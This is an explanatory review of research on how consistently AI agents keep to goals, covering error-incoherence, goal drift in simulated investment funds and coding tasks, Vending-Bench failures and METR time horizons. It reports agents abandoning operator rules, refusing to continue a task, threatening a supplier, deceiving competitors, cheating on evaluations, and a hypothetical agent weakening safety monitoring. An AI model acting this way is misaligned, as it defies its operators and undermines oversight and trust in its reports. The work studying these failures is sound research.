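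Bias can also reflect uncertainty rather than pursuit of the wrong aim. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated bias and variance from the probability that a model gave to each option. A model that always gives two options 50% each has no variance, so all of its error counts as bias.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues first grouped the questions by how long each model reasoned or how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length on every task. For open-ended safety questions, which had no single right answer, they measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, and this also rose with length.

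Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared each model's shorter attempts at a question with its longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This is the study's best evidence, because differences in difficulty or accuracy can't easily explain it.

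It still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A model that starts with a poor approach may take longer and also reach an unusual answer. When the researchers allowed the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused the incoherence, it should have risen. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger allowance may help models correct their mistakes. There is no evidence that the long, inconsistent attempts have the same cause as the more random searching of volunteers on stimulants, though the two may look similar.

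Averaging several attempts also helped. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Bias stayed the same, while variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. In the example of the better model, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. But an agent can't average actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

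### Larger models and the optimiser experiment

If intelligence makes behaviour less coherent, error-incoherence should rise with model size. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

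Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was shaped like a long, narrow valley and curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. After training, each model had to descend on its own, starting each step where its last one had ended.

Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that the average of many attempts approached that point sooner than individual attempts became reliable. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

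Critics replied that the smaller models missed the lowest point because they couldn't calculate the steps well, not because they were aiming elsewhere. This seems right, since all the models learned from the same optimiser. The experiment shows how errors can accumulate over a series of steps, but it gives little evidence about whether a capable model would have the right goal.

### What critics said about the measure

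The critics' main objection was that error-incoherence does not measure how coherently a system pursues a goal. A system that failed once in a million attempts, and differently each time, would score close to 1 for error-incoherence but could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. Critics also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build agents that can complete long and difficult tasks, which requires the agents to keep to an aim.

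The researchers answered that such training reduces a model's total error, but doesn't specifically control how much of the remaining error is erratic. They expect failures of very capable models to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They agreed with critics that the original paper's use of "incoherence" on its own was confusing, and changed the term to "error-incoherence". They also toned down a blog post that had overstated what the results meant for advanced AI.

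These positions are partly compatible. Total error indicates whether an agent can achieve a goal, and error-incoherence gives some information about its failures. An agent could become better at pursuing a goal while its rare failures became more varied.

The results also come from tasks with clear right answers, where training probably rewarded roughly what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues warn that steady errors could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then get better at achieving the wrong result. We therefore can't learn much from the study about models that learn to seek reward at their users' expense.

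### Keeping a goal under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original objective, so researchers have to follow the agent's actions over a whole task to detect it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, in which the model received news and decided which shares to buy and sell.

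Some runs included messages that pushed the agent towards the other goal. For example, an agent with instructions to reduce emissions might receive an email arguing that higher profits would help pensioners. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal. The researchers measured

drift = share invested correctly without pressure − share invested correctly under pressure

and counted negative values as 0. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

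All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. More capable models sometimes drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored over 0.9 on the profit goal, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

Some of this drift may have been a reasonable response to unclear instructions, since a human fund manager might also consider investors' complaints. When the researchers told the agents that they had only one goal and should ignore the other, drift almost disappeared. The stronger models responded more to this change in wording.

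In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily, to build up the fund, and then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for buying the wrong shares, even when the temporary stage lasted for 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

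To find out why agents drifted, the researchers replaced the temporary stage with filler text of the same length. Agents drifted much less in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. The researchers then filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. Drift increased with the number of examples, and models that had drifted more before tended to drift more again. This suggests that agents partly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

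### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If agents copy patterns, a reliable model might also copy an unreliable one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using newer models in the same investment simulation. They ran each test ten times and used a score from 0 (all the money in the right shares) to 1 (all in the wrong shares), with 0.5 for an even split.

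Under ordinary pressure over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, but every newer model showed almost no drift or none. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

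In the longest version of the test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models had identified the right goal and were putting new money into the right shares, but they acted on the goal only in part because they didn't sell all the wrong shares.

Some agents failed because they stuck too consistently to their original goal. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. For an operator who needs to correct an agent's goal, this failure is as serious as drift.

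It was also hard to predict which models would drift. The researchers gave the models contradictory instructions from the operator and the user to see which they would follow. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the operator and also resisted drift. But Qwen3-235B, which followed the operator next most often, drifted in several other tests, while some models that usually followed the user resisted drift better.

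The researchers ran a similar experiment in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. The effects of taking over from another agent depended heavily on the setting, so results from the investment simulation may not apply elsewhere.

Overall, newer models drifted much less than older ones in the original test. This is evidence that greater ability doesn't necessarily make goals less stable. But ability alone doesn't explain the results, because models from the same period varied widely and a smaller one, GPT-5 mini, was among the steadiest.

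### Coding agents with values of their own

Drift can also have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to skip a repeated security check because it slowed the program down. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule. The agent then had to complete 12 programming requests, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times with three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

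GPT-5 mini's behaviour changed most when the comments argued for security over efficiency. An AI judge looking for deliberate violations found none at the start, but by the ninth request the agent was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, the model drifted little. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy much more readily than away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and sometimes stopped making users' data anonymous, against its instructions.

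When an agent moves steadily towards security, a better explanation than erratic failure is that training gave it a preference for security and repeated arguments gradually made this preference outweigh the operator's rule. The agent has drifted from the goal it was given, but its own values may not have changed. Someone who can edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security problem.

The study tested only three models, each from a different company, so it can't show whether this kind of drift grows with ability. Some of the violations that occurred without any pressure looked like simple failures to follow the rule, and the small programs forced the agents into unusually stark choices.

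### Running a vending machine

Agents can also abandon a task without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) asked models to run a simulated vending machine. An agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It had to find suppliers, order products, set prices and keep the machine stocked. None of these jobs is hard, but a run could last for 2,000 messages.

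The researchers ran each model five times. These are some of the results, with one person's single attempt for comparison. The amounts include cash and unsold stock.

| | Average at the end | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, but in one run it sold nothing. It tried to stock the machine before an order had arrived, failed, and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then refused to continue, insisting the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after a similar misunderstanding, threatened a supplier with legal action and eventually gave the supplier one second to respond.

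Many of these failures began with the same mistake. An agent received an expected delivery date and assumed that the goods would be there that morning, although they arrived later in the day. A person could have waited and checked again, but the agents responded erratically and in different ways.

The agents didn't fail simply because they ran out of memory. Each could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its history reached this limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse when the researchers let it see more of its history.

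Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a full simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a competitive version in which several agents each run a machine. In one such competition, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The rules have changed too much for a direct comparison with the 2025 results, but current agents can clearly run the business for much longer.

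They have other faults. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which created the test, reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but the newer Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour. An agent that deceives a competitor to make more money is still pursuing the goal of running a profitable business, so this problem differs from the breakdowns of 2025.

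### Longer tasks as evidence of coherence

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

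Long tasks require great reliability at each step. If any mistake ruins a task, an agent with a 1% risk of a mistake at each step will complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks. A 1% risk of abandoning the aim at each step would do as much harm. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent would need about a 99.93% chance of getting each one right. If the number of steps doubles, it must roughly halve its risk of a mistake at each step to keep the same chance of success.

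Agents can also succeed by correcting themselves. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, will do as well as one that makes irreparable mistakes on 0.1% of steps. Either way, an agent that often forgot or abandoned its goal could not complete long tasks.

Models don't fail at a constant rate on real tasks, however. If they did, GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

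If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, these figures mean that two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed. The formula for software tests then gives an error-incoherence of roughly 0.17. At least on these tasks, most of its failures therefore seem to have come from steady limits on its ability rather than random lapses.

Time horizons are an imperfect measure of coherence. They describe how long a task would take a person, while an agent may finish it sooner and in fewer steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also points out that the software around a model often limits the length of the tasks it can complete. Better tools for saving notes or retrying failed steps could lengthen the horizon without any change in the model.

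The estimates are also uncertain, although the upward trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could change a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

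*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Much of the progress has been on tasks that a program can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff didn't find any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents that can keep to a clear goal for a long time may still do badly when they have to decide for themselves what is worth doing.

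A passing score also doesn't prove that an agent pursued the intended goal. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). An agent that looks for ways to cheat may be consistently pursuing a high score.

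An agent could also fail by pursuing its task too persistently, which is almost the opposite of losing track of a goal. For example, it might take a routine instruction as permission to weaken safety monitoring that was slowing it down.
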